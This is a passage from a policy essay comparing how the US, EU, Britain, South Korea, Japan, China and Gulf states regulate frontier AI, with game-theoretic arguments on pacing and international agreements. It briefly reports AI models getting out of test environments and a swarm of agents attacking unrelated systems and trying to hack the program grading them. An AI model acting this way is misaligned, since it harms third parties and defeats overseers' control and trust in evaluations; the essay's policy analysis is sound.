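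The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but that December Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to challenge state laws that impede American leadership in AI, and threatening to withhold some infrastructure money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may make other states hesitate. In July 2026, the original FRONTIER Act would also have replaced state rules with a uniform national standard (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

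A uniform standard would have advantages, because a company can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, and a federal agency can hire experts that most states can't. But a federal law that replaced the state rules with weaker ones or none would leave the country with less control than it has now.

### The European Union

The EU has the broadest legal powers of any democratic government in the table. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

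The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

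Four months of enforcement is too short a time to show whether the Commission will use these powers firmly. Models released before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. The code of practice that tells companies how to meet their duties was due in May 2025 and came out in July. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a separate part of the act, on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The proposal shows that the EU is willing to change its timetable under pressure from business, although it didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

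The European Commission's AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but they do much more than test frontier models. The office also promotes European AI, which gives it the same kind of conflict of interest as the old US Atomic Energy Commission. The conflict may be milder in Europe because most of the companies the office has to restrain are American, but that also limits the EU's reach. It can keep a model out of Europe and fine the developer, but it would struggle to stop the developer from training the model or using it internally in California.

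### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-funded public body of its kind. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has tested models from leading American companies, sometimes before release, and publishes research on what the models can do. Britain can therefore learn a good deal about foreign models even though it has no developer as large as OpenAI.

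Companies give the UK's AI Security Institute access by agreement and could withdraw it. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but it has still not passed such a law. The institute is also part of the government's science and technology department and has no legal independence. If its scientists found something alarming a week before a model's release, they could warn ministers and the company but could not stop the release.

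South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models, including those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop them. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Because the fine is so small, these orders will mainly influence companies that care about their reputation or want to keep doing business with the government.

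Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly promotes AI. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, which have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalties. Japan also has an AI safety institute, but no authority can block an AI model the way the country's nuclear regulator kept a reactor shut in 2024. A rich state can evidently learn to control one dangerous technology firmly and still choose to regulate the next one lightly.

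### China and the Gulf states

China is much poorer than the others, yet it has had binding rules for longer. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. Regulators can ask how a company trained its model and what data it used, and can order it to suspend the service. They had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

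China's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the assessment tests whether a chatbot produces forbidden political content. A model could pass this test and still be good at designing weapons. The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public, so they do little about the dangers of internal use. In 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a framework that discusses the risk of losing control of AI, but it isn't binding.

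China has built a system that can delay or suspend a public AI service, and it could extend that system to other dangers. It is less certain that officials would learn about those dangers in time. On Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, engineers have good reason to keep quiet about a problem when the state that asks about it may also punish them for it. China's aviation regulator partly overcame this by inviting foreign inspectors, but China seems less likely to do the same for AI, which both it and the United States treat as a matter of national security.

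In the Gulf, the state often backs the developer directly. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the country's main AI company. In the United Arab Emirates, a government research institute develops the Falcon models, and G42, the largest AI company, has close ties to the ruling family. Both countries have published ethical principles for AI, and Freedom House rates both "Not Free". The Emirates is about as rich as France, but Saudi income per head is lower than South Korea's.

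A government that owns a developer can inspect or halt a model without passing a law. But it profits from the model, and no independent court, press or legislature is likely to challenge its decision. This arrangement worries people who compare AI with oil, although neither country yet depends on AI for its income.

### Does income explain the pattern?

Three of the eight governments (the EU, South Korea and China) can order developers to act under a general AI law and penalise them if they don't. This count treats the EU as one government and leaves out the American states. Average income per head is about $30,000 across these three and about $49,000 across the other five, so the richer governments in this group have somewhat weaker legal powers.

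This is weak evidence that wealth weakens regulation. If governments' powers were unrelated to income, three governments picked at random would average this low about one time in ten. The result also depends on what counts as a power. South Korea's fines are tiny, while the American government may have an informal veto and the Gulf states can give orders as owners. Measuring money spent on testing gives a different result again, with Britain doing well and the United States badly.

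Where the industry is based may matter more than wealth. The United States has most of the leading developers, so strict federal rules would fall mainly on its own companies, whereas the EU's rules fall mostly on foreign ones. But California hosts more of these companies than any other place and has regulated them, and China has binding rules for its own industry. Politics must also be part of the explanation, because the U.S. president opposes AI regulation while California has passed it, even though income and industry are roughly the same in both cases.

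### Failing, or just beginning

On the pessimistic reading, rich states have the money and the warnings they need and are failing to act on them. The United States, which has the most powerful AI industry, spends 3 cents per person on its civilian testing body, lets developers choose their own auditors and has tried to stop its states from regulating AI. A lack of money does not plausibly explain these choices, which the country made in a year when three of its leading AI companies admitted that their models had got out of test environments.

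On an optimistic reading, governments are regulating AI faster than they regulated earlier technologies. The United States took 20 years from the start of civilian nuclear power to separate nuclear safety from nuclear promotion, and West Germany took about 15 years after thalidomide to require proof that drugs were safe and effective. The EU passed its AI Act within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and California passed its law within three. The three bills in Congress are much stronger than what most politicians would support a year earlier. Even the voluntary accord could be a first step, since a later law could make the parts of the system it names compulsory.

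The laws are incomplete because they are new, but that does not explain why the British and American testing bodies have diverged. Both countries announced their bodies in November 2023. Three years later, the British body has about eight times the budget of the American one and still publishes its work. The American body has lost two directors and stopped publishing, at an age when a regulator should be gaining staff and authority. On resources and independence, the evidence therefore favours the pessimistic reading for the United States. It is too early to judge the EU, because the Commission has barely had time to use its powers.

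The optimistic reading will look more plausible if, over the next few months, the American companies meet their January deadlines and publish what their auditors find, and the new Congress funds the testing body and takes up the bills again. Even if the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, became law in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028.

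## The speed of AI progress and rivalry between states

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. That is a normal delay for a law, but AI can change a great deal in that time. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video game development, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for the company's new model.

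AI is also getting cheaper to use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, it would fall about 47-fold in 18 months (13^1.5), so a task that took $100,000 of computing would take about $2,100. Thousands of groups might be able to afford a dangerous ability by the time a law applied, even if only a few well-funded ones could when Congress passed it.

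### Decades, years and months

Income changes institutions far more slowly than AI advances, if it changes them at all. The clearest effects Treisman finds take about twenty years to appear, and a country growing at 2 percent a year needs 35 years to double its income. Future growth is therefore very unlikely to improve any country's institutions in time to govern the AI models of the next few years.

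This matters less for countries that are already rich, because they can use the institutions they have. For them, the question is how fast they can pass laws and hire experts. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce its duties on general-purpose models more than five years later. (Legislators added those duties along the way, so a slow law can at least adapt before it passes.)

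Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments that act early know little and may stifle useful technology or lock in bad rules, while those that wait may lose the chance to govern it at all. They recommend that governments build up their capacity now, before knowing exactly which rules they will need.

The gap between months and decades can overstate the problem, because skill at freelance work doesn't measure danger and a government doesn't need a new law for every model. A duty to test models before release applies equally well to a model that is fifty times better. Numerical thresholds go out of date faster. California and the EU both identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, but as training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold can become as capable as older ones above it.

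### Whether governments can move faster

A shock can speed up legislation. Congress passed the 1938 drug law within a year of the deaths that prompted it. AI had a smaller shock in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives this incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

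The political response was quick but not very strong. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. Two weeks later the companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump, but by December Congress had still not passed a law. A worse incident might lead Congress to pass one, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

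Governments can also use powers they already have. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks so the company could comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. So the United States can quickly hold back a model without a new AI law. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they are a poor tool for checking what a model does inside the company that built it.

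AI might make regulators faster. An agency as small as the FDA was in 1960 could use it to check translations, compare thousands of incident reports or test other models around the clock. However, AI developers have the same tools and usually get the best ones first. A regulator that used a developer's model to inspect that developer would depend on the company much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

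### When harms come to light slowly

If governments can't speed up enough, they could try to slow the technology down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast a society should adopt a new technology when the society learns about the harms only over time. In their model, optimal adoption is gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

They also find that if the harms are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In an invented example, an industry can adopt a technology now or wait a year, by which time everyone will know whether it is dangerous. Adopting now brings an extra year of benefits, worth 1. The technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, an industry that already depends on it can't give it up in time and suffers harm equal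 to 8 times the technology's productivity in the second year.

If productivity stays at 1, the expected harm is 0.8 (0.1 × 8 × 1), so the technology is worth adopting now. If productivity doubles to 2, the expected harm is 1.6 and it is better to wait. But a company that bears only a quarter of the harm expects to lose 0.4 even if productivity doubles, so it adopts immediately in both cases. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that companies adopt at the wrong pace when they don't bear all of the harm. According to Quartz, they tentatively recommended taxing the technology and restricting its use in particular sectors.

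Trammell and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argue that faster growth can be safer because it shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous stage. They differ from Acemoglu and Lensman partly over what happens during a delay. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting helps because people learn about the technology before they depend on it.

Amodei argues that pausing AI development in 2023 would have achieved little, because models couldn't yet act coherently enough to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Acemoglu and Lensman's model is about adoption across the economy, and slower adoption wouldn't prevent an accident with an AI system that its developer was still testing.

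The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies liable after they cause harm often works better than restricting them in advance. This is a good argument when a company can afford to pay for the harm. It is weaker for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company faces the same bankruptcy whether the damage is slightly or vastly more than it can pay.

### Two states and one safety measure

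A single government could weigh these gains and losses for its whole country, but rival states each decide for themselves. Suppose a state loses 3 by adopting a safety measure that benefits it and its rival by 2 each, because an accident in either state would harm both. A state that adopts the measure alone has a net loss of 1 (2 − 3). If both adopt it, each has a net gain of 1 (2 + 2 − 3). But whatever one state does, the other is better off by 1 if it doesn't adopt the measure.

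Greater wealth could solve this problem. If richer people value safety more, as the models of safety demand assume, the benefit might rise to 4. Adopting alone then brings a gain of 1, so both states adopt.

Now suppose adopting alone also lets the rival pull ahead, so the adopter loses 2 and the rival gains 2. A state that adopts alone again has a net loss of 1, so neither state does it.

| | Both adopt | Neither adopts | One adopts: result for the adopter | One adopts: result for the rival |
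|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 2 | 1 each | 0 each | −1 | 2 |
| Benefit of 4 | 5 each | 0 each | 1 | 4 |
| Benefit of 4, lead worth 2 | 5 each | 0 each | −1 | 6 |

Even more wealth could solve the problem again, since each state would adopt alone once the benefit rose above 5. But a lead in AI may also become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. If the value of being ahead rose as much as the benefit did, no amount of wealth would be enough.

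An agreement could work instead. In the last row, a state gets 5 by keeping the agreement and 6 by breaking it, so any penalty above 1 would deter cheating. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be above 2. A state with a large lead has more freedom than the example suggests, because it could adopt some measures alone and still be ahead.

### Calls to slow down

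Many people who build AI describe their situation in similar terms. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number of signatures as 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but it doesn't call for a pause. It argues that no company or country can slow AI development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

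Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Second, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. The outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible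 and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

If each generation of models took six months to build, a 90-day wait would increase that to nine months. Four generations would then take three years instead of two. So the limit would have to last about three years to gain one of the extra years Amodei hopes for, and progress would still be fast compared with legislation.

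David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had made a similar charge in September, suggesting that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation than Sacks does but also distrusts Amodei's role in it, because Anthropic is ahead in the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

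The charge of regulatory capture depends on how the law is written. Making every company wait equally long would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, while limiting only models more capable than any before them would mostly restrain the leaders and let others catch up. It would also be odd for a company that only wanted protection from competitors to request strong evaluators and a power to block training, since the government could use them against that company too.

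The outline also needs political support. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit and that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But Trump could veto a bill. He told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage [AI], not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

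### Agreements between rivals

Rival states have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from far away. The ban left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

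AI is somewhere between these cases. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what is running in them. Monitoring will become harder as costs fall, because a given level of ability will need less hardware.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel might help them avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country can build. The two countries are still competing, and in November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports.

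The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, has more detailed commitments, but the main rivals did not join. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

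The developers who signed promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories commit to publishing findings from their evaluations and to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents. But they set no common limit on risk, and they leave open whether incident reporting needs a new cooperation mechanism. In the two-state example, these commitments are closer to announcing an intention to adopt than to an agreement with inspections and penalties. Still, a promise to build shutdown mechanisms could be valuable even if nobody else makes it, because a developer has its own reasons to stop a model that is out of control.

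Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which is how the aviation industry learned much of what it knows about safety. A year would be fast for a global agreement, but in about that time the best AI agents' score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent.

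Guterres can't make the leading states take part. In a September speech to the UN, Trump ruled out joining any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reports. But three days later the White House announced the incident channel with China, so his administration may be more willing to deal directly with its main rival than to accept oversight by an international body.
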